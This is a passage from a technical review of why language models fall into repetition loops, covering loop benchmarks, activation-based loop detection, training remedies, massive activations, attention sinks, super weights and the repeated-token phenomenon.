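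This is milder than an endless loop, but it shows that repetition doesn't require a model to generate one token after another. Evaluations can also easily miss the problem. A common one measures the perplexity of such a model's text under another language model, and the more repetitive texts scored better, just as looping text scored well under GPT-2. Removing one direction did not eliminate the repetition in the smallest model. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold for excessive repetition that only 5 percent of a sample of BBC news articles exceeded. Before the correction, 90 percent of the model's texts exceeded it, and afterwards 74 percent did.

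## Reasoning models that go in circles

A reasoning model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. In good working, the model often returns to earlier steps to check them or try another approach. A model that has learned to do this can get stuck repeating a sentence word for word, or restating the same idea in slightly different words for thousands of tokens.

### Number loops and statement loops

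Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied these failures with LoopBench, a set of 700 problems generated with GPT-5, with 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are long arithmetic, usually to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division and Newton's method for roots. The other four are puzzles with many steps: the Tower of Hanoi, rings of truth-tellers and liars, paths through a grid with obstacles, and logicians who deduce hidden numbers. The model is instructed to write out every step.

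A number loop is a repeating run of digits that lasts more than 500 tokens in total. A statement loop is a sentence or group of sentences that keeps recurring. The table gives the share of LoopBench problems on which some of the models looped.

| Model | Type | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% |
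| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 19.0% | 0.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | Reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Number loops occurred in every type of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. But reasoning doesn't always make looping worse, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both looped slightly less with thinking on than off. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

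The rates also depend heavily on the sampling temperature, which was 0.6 for the open models in the table. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92 percent of the problems at a temperature of 0.1 and on 19 percent at 1.0. Its statement loops fell from 61 to 4 percent, while its number loops fell only by about half, from 31 to 15 percent.

LoopBench is meant to provoke loops, and the same 7B model looped on fewer than 8 percent of problems in two ordinary benchmarks. Duan and colleagues print one example problem for each of LoopBench's seven tasks, and three of the seven are flawed. The first is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros and could itself count as a number loop. The second is to find a path across a grid where each move changes the sum of the coordinates by one, but no path exists because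 every point with a sum divisible by three is blocked. In the third, perfectly rational logicians can see the rest of their row and know its total, so each could work out the hidden number immediately, yet the puzzle states that they all fail for 35 rounds. A model that loops on an impossible puzzle has still failed, since it should report that there is no answer. But LoopBench partly measures how models handle impossible problems, as well as hard ones.

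### From an impasse to a loop

According to Duan and colleagues, a statement loop develops in stages. First, the model reaches a point where no next step leads to a solution. It then writes a cluster of sentences that open with words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" and repeat the same meaning in different words. Finally, it begins repeating one passage verbatim.

To detect repeated meaning, Duan and colleagues averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. In the cases they show, the sequence of clusters settled into a regular cycle well before the text did. One cluster contained both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem". In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal outputs, words like "Wait" were most frequent and received the most attention just before the verbatim loop. They conclude that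 attention to these words drives the loop. But they did not remove the words or block attention to them, so the words could equally be a symptom of the model being stuck. Number loops begin differently, usually when a long calculation produces a run of repeating digits.

Circling back is common in failed reasoning generally. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed attempts at AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B repeatedly resumed from a step it had already identified as wrong in 83 percent of its failures under greedy decoding and 48 percent under top-p sampling.

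It is not obvious why an impasse should lead to a loop when it could just lead to a wrong guess. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, offer an explanation based on what is hard to learn. Suppose that at some point the training text goes back to an earlier step with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the one correct step forward. Going back is easy to learn. The correct step is hard, because the model can't tell it apart from the other candidates. If there are $n$ candidates in all, the best the model can do is to divide the remaining probability among them:

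$$P(\text{go back}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each step forward}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each of the five possible steps forward has probability 0.14, while going back has probability 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore goes back, reaches the same point and goes back again, even though the training text moved forward 70 percent of the time.

Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on paths through a graph with these same numbers. Under greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the fork. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of cases, while guessing a branch would have reached it in 20 percent. With shorter branches, the correct one was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

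A second experiment produced loops without any hard step. The training paths included every branch equally often, but the model learned slight preferences and kept them from one visit to the next. Its top-ranked branch stayed the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits. Its second-ranked branch stayed the same on 60 percent, even though greedy decoding never picked it, so the model was not simply copying its earlier choice.

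The behavior of real models fits the first explanation. On AIME problems under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned to imitate. The small model looped on 51 percent of the hardest problems and 13 percent of the easiest. In one case, it kept re-deriving that each two-letter word in a puzzle was a sorted pair, then repeated a single sentence about it endlessly. When QwQ-32B took over just before the final loop, it made progress. So the loop depended on the probabilities of the model continuing the text as well as on the text itself.

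Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, whereas Duan and colleagues report no clear link with size. The LoopBench figures support both views. The looping rate falls from 62 to 56 to 50 percent as the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs increase from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, but it stays near 30 percent for Qwen3 models of similar sizes.

A model can also get stuck when it doesn't know a fact. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. With thinking switched off, the smallest model looped in seven of eight runs when listing the 88 constellations. In one run, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans", though the numbering stayed correct to the end.

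### Signs inside the model

When a loop begins, the entropy of the next-token distribution falls to near zero. Duan and colleagues also compared the activations for the same token, such as the "But" that opens a sentence, in successive cycles. In later cycles, their cosine similarity (which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction) came close to 1 across the layers, and the distance between them fell almost to zero. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because by then the token and a long stretch of text before it are identical in the two cycles. But it shows that the model's activations barely change with the number of times the passage has already appeared.

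The attention pattern helps explain why. In both loops and normal text, the models attended mostly to the first few tokens, which act as attention sinks, and to the last 128 or so. In a loop, the recent tokens are all copies of the same passage, so most of the attention that doesn't go to the first tokens goes to those copies. This fits the self-reinforcement seen in ordinary repetition loops, though Duan and colleagues only observed the attention and did not change it.

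The decoding rule can then make it impossible for the model to leave the loop. Chen and Wang fed eleven models, including a reasoning model, up to 200 copies of the same passage. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, the model had only one token to choose from at every point in the last ten copies for 71 to 100 percent of passages, depending on the model, while under pure sampling this happened for no passages.

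### Recognising a loop and predicting one

A loop is easy to recognise once it is under way. Duan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of two models, and every classifier distinguished looping from normal text with over 99 percent accuracy. A program that searched the output for repeated text could detect loops about as well.

Reasoning that goes in circles is harder to recognise when it doesn't repeat the exact wording. *Speculative Probing* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label chains of thought that looped without making progress, then trained classifiers to detect these loops from the activations of two Qwen3.5 models. The classifiers were 87 to 91.5 percent accurate.

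Prediction is harder still, because the alarm has to come before the verbatim loop starts. The model's confidence is a poor signal for this, since a model can be just as confident in a loop as in a correct calculation. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) used artificial data to test a monitor based on token probabilities. The monitor raised an alarm on 63 percent of healthy sequences but caught only 42 percent of confident loops.

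Duan and colleagues used the activations instead, together with a cumulative sum, a standard method for detecting when a series of measurements has shifted. It works as follows:

1. After each sentence $i$, average the last layer's activations over the sentence to get a vector $h_i$.
2. Compute a score $x_i = w^\top h_i + b$ with the linear classifier trained to recognise loops. A positive score means that the sentence resembles looping text.
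3. Subtract a reference value $r$, the average score in normal outputs, and add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

4. Raise an alarm when the total has stayed above a threshold for several sentences in a row, between three and five depending on the model. The threshold is somewhat higher than the largest total in a set of normal outputs.

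For example, suppose that $r$ is 0.2, the threshold is 2 and the alarm requires three sentences above the threshold. Scores of 0.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.9 give totals of 0, 0.7, 1.5, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.7, so the alarm goes off at the sixth sentence. A single high score would not have triggered it.

Across eight models under greedy decoding, the method caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops before verbatim repetition began. For the loops it caught, the warning came an average of 37 to 51 sentences early, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. This is good evidence that the activations change before the text visibly repeats. But the method also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal outputs. The threshold was set above every value in a sample of 50 normal outputs per model, so the sample was evidently too small to represent the rest.

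False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, where about half the outputs looped. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs would loop. At the rates for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method would catch 37 of them and raise 228 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. That might be acceptable if the response to an alarm is minor, but not if it means stopping the model.

Duan and colleagues also tried inserting a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." When they did this after a statement loop had started, the 7B model finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80 percent of cases. When they did it at the early alarm, the figure was 88 percent. Both figures include runs that finished with a wrong answer. Still, one short sentence was usually enough to end the loop, so these loops are less stable than the near-zero entropy suggests, because new text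 can easily end a loop that the model would almost never leave by sampling.

### Training against loops

The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, but it can also damage text that requires repetition. When Lazaridis and colleagues applied a strong penalty to a Gemma 4 model writing a program, 22 of 30 outputs ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a popular penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage, lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. In their tests, a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred preserved accuracy, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs, such as lists and records, ran to the limit.

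Training can address the problem earlier. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, published in January 2026, describes the company's small reasoning model for phones and reports what share of its answers looped after each stage of training.

| Stage | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which introduces worked reasoning | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
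| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Training the model to imitate worked reasoning barely reduced looping. The large drop came with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Liquid AI generated six answers for each prompt, and whenever one looped, it became the rejected answer regardless of its quality score. The company also penalised repeated word sequences during reinforcement learning. It did not test that penalty separately from the rest of the stage, but the penalty probably contributed, because reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce loops. Phi-4-reasoning looped on about 41 percent of LoopBench problems, and a version with additional reinforcement learning looped on about 42 percent.

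A later method changes the model's preferences only at the token where a loop begins. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, describes generating looping answers, finding the first token of the first repeat, and training the model to prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives at that position. In an early version of the company's 2.6-billion-parameter model, the looping rate on hard problems fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent. In Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9 to 1 percent under greedy decoding. Scores on standard tests also rose because loops cut off fewer answers.

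The token "the" began 11.4 percent of loops, more than any other, while "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together began about 8 percent. Words of doubt seldom begin the repeated passage itself, though they may be typical of the stage before a verbatim loop. Training for too long created new loops, and suppressing one set of loop-starting tokens could expose others, so Liquid AI recommends several rounds of training.

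Before this training, the models scored better at higher temperatures, but afterwards they did best with nearly greedy decoding. This means that much of the benefit of randomness had come from avoiding loops. Pipis and colleagues had already described temperature as a stopgap. In one version of their graph task, a temperature of 1 reduced the loops, but the model's paths were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

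Removing a loop doesn't supply the missing step or fact. Lazaridis and colleagues edited the weights of four Gemma 4 models, in some cases changing only two or three neurons. On new prompts and random seeds, the edits reduced the number of looping outputs from 46 to 12 of 384. But when the researchers allowed longer outputs, the two larger models' remaining failures shifted towards endless self-correction about facts the models could not recall.

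### Loops that run through repeated prompts

A model can also go in circles across separate outputs when each output becomes part of the next prompt. In the GPT-4o-mini loops described earlier, Kaplanski varied the amount of inserted text. When the model kept adding to a growing text, inserting about 40 on-topic tokens was enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from the undisturbed runs they were paired with. About 35 percent of undisturbed pairs also ended in different clusters, so the insertion accounts for only about 15 percentage points. Off-topic text had almost no effect.

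Lasting change took much more inserted text. When the model could read the full history, it took about 400 tokens for half the runs to leave their original cluster and still be outside it at the end, and about 1,500 for half to remain in the cluster they had first moved to. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, neither share reached half with any insertion of up to 400 tokens, because the inserted text soon dropped out of the prompt.

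In loops where each output replaced the previous text, almost any insertion seemed to redirect the model. Most of this effect was an artefact, because the inserted text became the next input. When Kaplanski showed the model the text without making it the next input, only 12 to 32 percent of runs switched. How stable a loop appears therefore depends on what text the surrounding software keeps. Kaplanski calls the patterns "attractor-like" but doesn't claim they are attractors in the mathematical sense.

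Repeated paraphrasing produces a more specific kind of replacement loop, in which the model tends to alternate between two wordings. Wang and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds and measured the edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, scaled so that 0 means identical. Their score is one minus the average distance, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. In English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and GPT-4o-mini 0.83. A single direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68, equivalent to a score of 0.32. Given a sentence about the US Senate filibuster, GPT-4o-mini alternated between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" against "dominating" the minority and a "protection" against "overpowering" it.

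Wang and colleagues argue that the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible, so if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. A model asked to reword B needs a different sentence with the same meaning, and A is already a probable choice. In support of this explanation, the cycle grew from two steps to three when the model also saw the previous version and had to avoid repeating either one. Other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth, also produced two-step cycles.

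The cycle also persisted when Wang and colleagues edited 5 percent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. The selection rule helped maintain the cycle. In the main experiments, each round generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random instead weakened the cycle.

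## Massive activations, attention sinks and the endlessly repeated word

In most transformers, a few entries of the residual stream grow to thousands of times the size of their neighbours at a few tokens. These massive activations are part of the model's normal operation. Problems arise when something removes them or when they appear at the wrong token. They can appear at the wrong token when a model has to repeat one word many times, and the model eventually writes something else.

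### A few enormous values

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. They found such values in many models, including these three:

| Model | Largest value | Second largest | Median | Tokens that carry them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | The first token, and the first full stop or newline |
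| LLaMA-2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | The first token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

Massive activations are very rare. When LLaMA-2 7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values at each layer are massive, and they always occur in the same two dimensions of the residual stream. They appear suddenly in the output of the second of 32 layers, stay almost the same size until layer 30, and then shrink.

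The values hardly depend on the text either. Across 100 long passages, the largest activation in LLaMA-2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations only at the layer where they first appear, then ran the remaining layers normally. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity in the 7B model and from 4.88 to 5,729 in the 13B model. The 7B model's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting the same activations to their average over many texts changed almost nothing, and zeroing an equal number of median-sized activations did no harm.

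So these values have to be large, but they don't have to vary. They work like a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models store it at the first token because every later token can attend to that position, and at punctuation because little meaning is lost there.

Perplexity doesn't show what the damaged text looks like, but *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives one example from the diffusion model LLaDA-8B. One dimension of that model's activations is very large at every position, not just at a few tokens. Removing it sent the model into repetitive loops whatever the prompt. Removing the largest dimension of Llama 3.1 8B only slightly reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems, perhaps because no single dimension dominates in that model.

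### From the spike to the sink

Once the massive activations are in place in LLaMA-2 7B, attention shifts abruptly, and from layer 3 onward most of it goes to the two tokens that carry them. These tokens are attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention despite having little meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how massive activations lead to attention sinks in Llama and Qwen models.

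The chain begins at the first token, which can attend only to itself. All of its attention weight falls on its own value vector, whatever its query and key are. Attention therefore applies the same fixed linear map to every first token, and this map turns the token's vector toward a particular direction, $s$. The vectors of full stops and newlines turn toward $s$ for a similar reason, because in many early-layer heads each of these tokens attends mostly to itself.

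Massive activations depend much more on a token's position than on which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary entry in first position in seven models, and in each model more than 98 percent of the entries developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so later in the sequence. Most of the tokens that did not develop them in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had hardly moved from their initial values.

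An early feed-forward layer then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. In most recent models, this layer has a gate, a second branch that scales the first:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ is close to $x$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. If SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged, each output is a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$, so it grows with the square of the input. For the few dimensions $k$ that spike, one term dominates:

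$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

The factor $\lambda_k$ is very large in these dimensions and small elsewhere. A token that lies twice as far along $s$ gets a spike four times as large. Because all the spiking dimensions share nearly the same $s$, they grow in fixed proportion to one another.

The residual stream carries the spike through the middle layers, which barely change it because the values they add in those dimensions are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers add values of about the same size as the spike but with the opposite sign, which cancels it.

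In between, normalisation turns very different tokens with the same spike into nearly the same sparse vector, which attention can use. Suppose a stream of 4,096 entries contains one entry of 2,600, one of −1,500, and others of about 0.2 in size. Dividing by the root mean square, which is about 47, leaves the two large entries at about 55 and −32 and the rest at about 0.004 in size. The small entries held whatever distinguished this token from others with the same spike, and they are now almost zero.

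Each head computes its keys from the normalised vectors, so the key of a spike token hardly changes from one text to the next. In some heads, ordinary queries match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens, so most of the attention weight goes to the spike token, which becomes a sink. Other heads form no sink because their queries match ordinary keys better.

A sink's value vector is also nearly constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already split LLaMA-2 7B's attention output into the part from the sink tokens and the part from all other tokens, and the sink part was almost identical at every position. When a head has no useful token to attend to, it can therefore put its attention weight on the sink and add very little information.

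### One weight out of billions

The large factors $\lambda_k$ come from a few unusually large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$. If the model can't do without the spike, deleting one of those entries should severely damage the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single parameter, which they called a super weight, can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce test accuracy to the level of guessing. The super weight is in the $W_{\text{down}}$ of an early layer, and deleting it shrinks the massive activation it normally produces.

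Apple's research summary, *The “Super Weight”*, describes the output of Llama-7B after the deletion as complete gibberish. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, prints a sample. When asked about its favourite condiment, the intact model answered "mustard", while the damaged one produced a short string of punctuation mixed with Greek and Chinese characters. Yu and colleagues report that the deletion moves most of the probability to very common words such as "the". Wesel's sample contains no such words, so the deletion may have other effects too, though one short sample is weak evidence.

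In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. The accuracy figures are for four-choice science questions, on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
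|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. Choosing the most probable of four answers is much easier than writing text, and a model can apparently still do it after losing the ability to write.

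In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights had no measurable effect. This doesn't establish Subramanian and colleagues' conclusion that not every model has super weights that matter this much. They had no published super weight positions for these five models and chose weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that produce activation spikes. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B yet harmless to remove, so size is a poor guide to which weights matter, and the search may have missed the ones that do.

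Small changes to these weights can also do harm. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 top-ranked super weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy fell from about 61 to 25 percent. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64 percent, though they ran that comparison only once.

### Where the 2026 papers disagree

The formula for $y_k$ depends on SiLU leaving its inputs almost unchanged. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption at the first token in six models by comparing the gate's values before and after SiLU, in direction (cosine similarity) and length. Both figures would be close to 1 if the assumption held. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in LLaMA-2 7B, but 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B. Mao and colleagues judge that only LLaMA-2 7B roughly satisfies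 the assumption, although a DeepSeek model based on Llama 8B scored nearly as high, at 0.92 and 0.77.

Mao and colleagues' own explanation centres on one entry of the vector that enters the feed-forward layer, which is entry 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one random sequence of five tokens, this entry was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the others, while every other entry at the first token was below 2 in absolute value. They then fed the layer random vectors. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest random value into entry 894, but not when they moved it into entry 0 or entry 1742.

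The reason lies in the weights. Let $x$ be the value of the special entry $i$. When $x$ is large and positive, the gate closes for every neuron $j$ whose gate weight $g_{ji}$ is negative, and the output approaches

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,g_{ji}>0} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,d_j$$

where $u_{ji}$ is the matching weight in $W_{\text{up}}$ and $d_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. In Llama 3.2 1B, a single neuron accounts for almost the entire sum, and its column $d_j$ already has the shape of a massive activation, with a few very large entries. In some other models, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, the entry has to be strongly negative instead of positive.

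The two accounts differ less than the objection suggests. In both, the output grows with the square of the input, and a few columns of the same matrix determine its shape. But Mao and colleagues' account doesn't require SiLU to leave its inputs unchanged, so it applies to more models. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that the normalisation just before the feed-forward layer contributes. In Qwen3-4B, the learned scale factors at the layer where the spike forms magnify the first token far more than the others. This could explain how one entry comes to stand out, though the two studies used different models.

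A bigger disagreement is over whether the spike causes the sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that the spike appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Since the spike never came after the sink, the sink is unlikely to cause it. Further experiments, which held the spiking dimensions at zero or at a typical value, showed that the spike's effect depended on the model's architecture.

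Mao and colleagues tested the link in Llama 3.2 1B by overwriting entry 894 at the first token. Normally, the first token received 89 percent of the attention in the next layer. When they set the entry to −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to 46 percent. Some of that 46 percent is unavoidable, because early tokens have few others to attend to. If every token in a ten-token sentence spread its attention evenly, the first token would still receive 29 percent.

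This is good evidence that the spike contributes to the sink in that model. But the first token's share stayed near 89 percent at every setting from −2.5 upward, including values that are normal for other tokens. Those other tokens don't become sinks, so something else in the first token's vector must matter too.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch with different designs. Their sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are among the heads.

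| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention and feed-forward layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, computed from current activations | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

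Extra normalisation and the bounded function both shrank the spikes but left plenty of sinks. Training only on late positions made the spikes ten times as large and produced far fewer sinks. The gates removed most of both. These results show that sinks can form without massive activations. None of the changes made perplexity noticeably worse, so a good model needs neither.

Shi and colleagues treat the sink as a consequence of the spike, and conclude that weakening it moderately is better than eliminating it. Their method zeroes some of the dimensions with large normalisation weights before attention. The reported gains are small, such as a rise in accuracy from 53.8 to 54.3 percent on one general knowledge test.

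The advice from Shi and colleagues is compatible with the training experiments. They altered models that had already learned to rely on spikes, whereas a model that never had spikes can learn another way to do the same job. This is also why zeroing four values can break LLaMA-2 7B, even though other designs work well with no massive activations.

Researchers agree less on why training produces the spikes. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 a learned key and value that belong to no token. The model performed as well as before and never developed massive activations, which suggests that they form to supply a missing bias. The experiments with gates suggest that sinks let a model reduce a head's output when it isn't useful. Qiu (2026), in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, proposes that such outliers serve to rescale the other values through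 normalisation.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) supports the view that the outliers come from the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training, and not from the architecture. It attributes their growth to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that switching weight decay off made the largest activation about three times as large, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

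### A word repeated a thousand times

Separate studies agree at least on the location of the spike. The columns that Mao and colleagues identified in LLaMA-2 7B belong to neurons 7890 and 10411 of the second layer. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had already found the same two neurons by another method in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. The two studies also agree on neurons 198 and 2427 in two models of the Llama 3 family.

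Yona and colleagues were investigating a failure that Nasr and colleagues had found in 2023. When told to repeat one word, ChatGPT and other models would do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text. Some of that text came from the training data, so the failure was also a privacy problem.

The explanation starts with a simple piece of algebra. Suppose every token so far is the same. Many current models mark position with rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys but leaves the values alone. Identical tokens therefore have identical values, $v_j = v$, and the attention output at position $i$ is

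$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j = v\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij} = v$$

If every copy of a repeated word has the same value vector, attention returns that vector whatever the queries and keys are, because the attention weights sum to one. The thousandth copy therefore gets the same output as the first, which can attend only to itself.

The rest of the layer treats each position separately, so it also gives the same result everywhere. The next layer then receives identical vectors, and the argument applies again, all the way to the top. Apart from rounding, the model computes exactly the same next-token probabilities after a thousand copies as after one. It has no way to count them. (Models such as GPT-2, which add a different position vector to each token at the start, escape this argument.)

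A real prompt also contains other tokens, such as a marker for the start of the text and the instruction to repeat. Let there be $k$ of these, followed by $n$ copies of the word. Write $a_j$ for the attention weights at the last copy. The copies cancel, and only the prefix separates the output from $v$:

$$\Big\|\sum_{j} a_j v_j - v\Big\| = \Big\|\sum_{j\le k} a_j\,(v_j - v)\Big\| \le 2r\sum_{j\le k} a_j \le \frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

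Here $r$ is the greatest length of any value vector and $\delta$ is the largest possible gap between two attention scores. The last step holds because softmax gives each token a weight of at most $e^{\delta}/n$ when there are at least $n$ tokens. Since $r$, $k$ and $\delta$ don't depend on $n$, the bound halves when the number of copies doubles.

For example, suppose the start marker is the only other token, and its attention score is 5 higher than each copy's. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the marker receives as much attention as 148 copies. Its share is 75 percent after 50 copies, 13 percent after 1,000, and less than 4 percent after 4,000.

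Yona and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the difference goes to zero for any number of layers. Because a real context window is finite, they also measured the difference in LLaMA-2, giving it a short prefix and 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". The output of the first attention layer moved close to its output for the word alone.

This matters because LLaMA-2 detects the start of the text in its first attention layer. The heads there attend from each token to tokens unlike it. The first token has no others to attend to, so it attends to itself, which produces a signal that activates the sink neurons in the next layer. After enough copies of one word, the latest copy also has almost no different tokens to attend to, so the layer's output is almost the same as at the start of a text. The sink neurons then produce massive activations at the copies, and later layers treat the copies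 as attention sinks.

How many times the word must be repeated varies by model. Yona and colleagues give about 450 for LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 for LLaMA-2 7B, 1,200 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 4,000 for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The researchers first switched off the sink neurons to test whether they produce the huge activations. The activations shrank both at the start marker, which is the first token, and at the copies of the repeated word, so the same neurons produce both. But switching them off also removed the spike that the model needs at the first token. The researchers therefore wrote a patch that leaves the first token alone and copies each neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally low, to every later position.

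With the patch, the model went back to repeating the word. Scores on five standard tests hardly changed in the three models tested; the largest drop was 1.8 points, and several scores rose slightly. A massive activation at the first token is therefore harmless, and the failure comes from extra ones at the copies of the word. But the only evidence that the patch restores repetition is a few printed examples, so it's unclear how reliably it works.

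The algebra also suggests why the model stops repeating. The instruction to repeat is in the prefix, and the prefix's share of attention shrinks with every copy. The state at the last copy comes to resemble the state of a single word at the beginning of a document. A document that opens with "poem" is unlikely to continue with "poem" a thousand times, so the model starts to write something else. In one printed example, the model switched from repeating "poem" to writing an essay about the United States in the 19th century, which soon fell into an ordinary repetition loop.

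Ordinary loops can last much longer than repetition of a single word because they usually repeat a phrase. The tokens in a phrase differ, so their value vectors differ too, and the attention output still depends on the attention weights. The first layer can still attend to different tokens, and copying grows stronger with each cycle.

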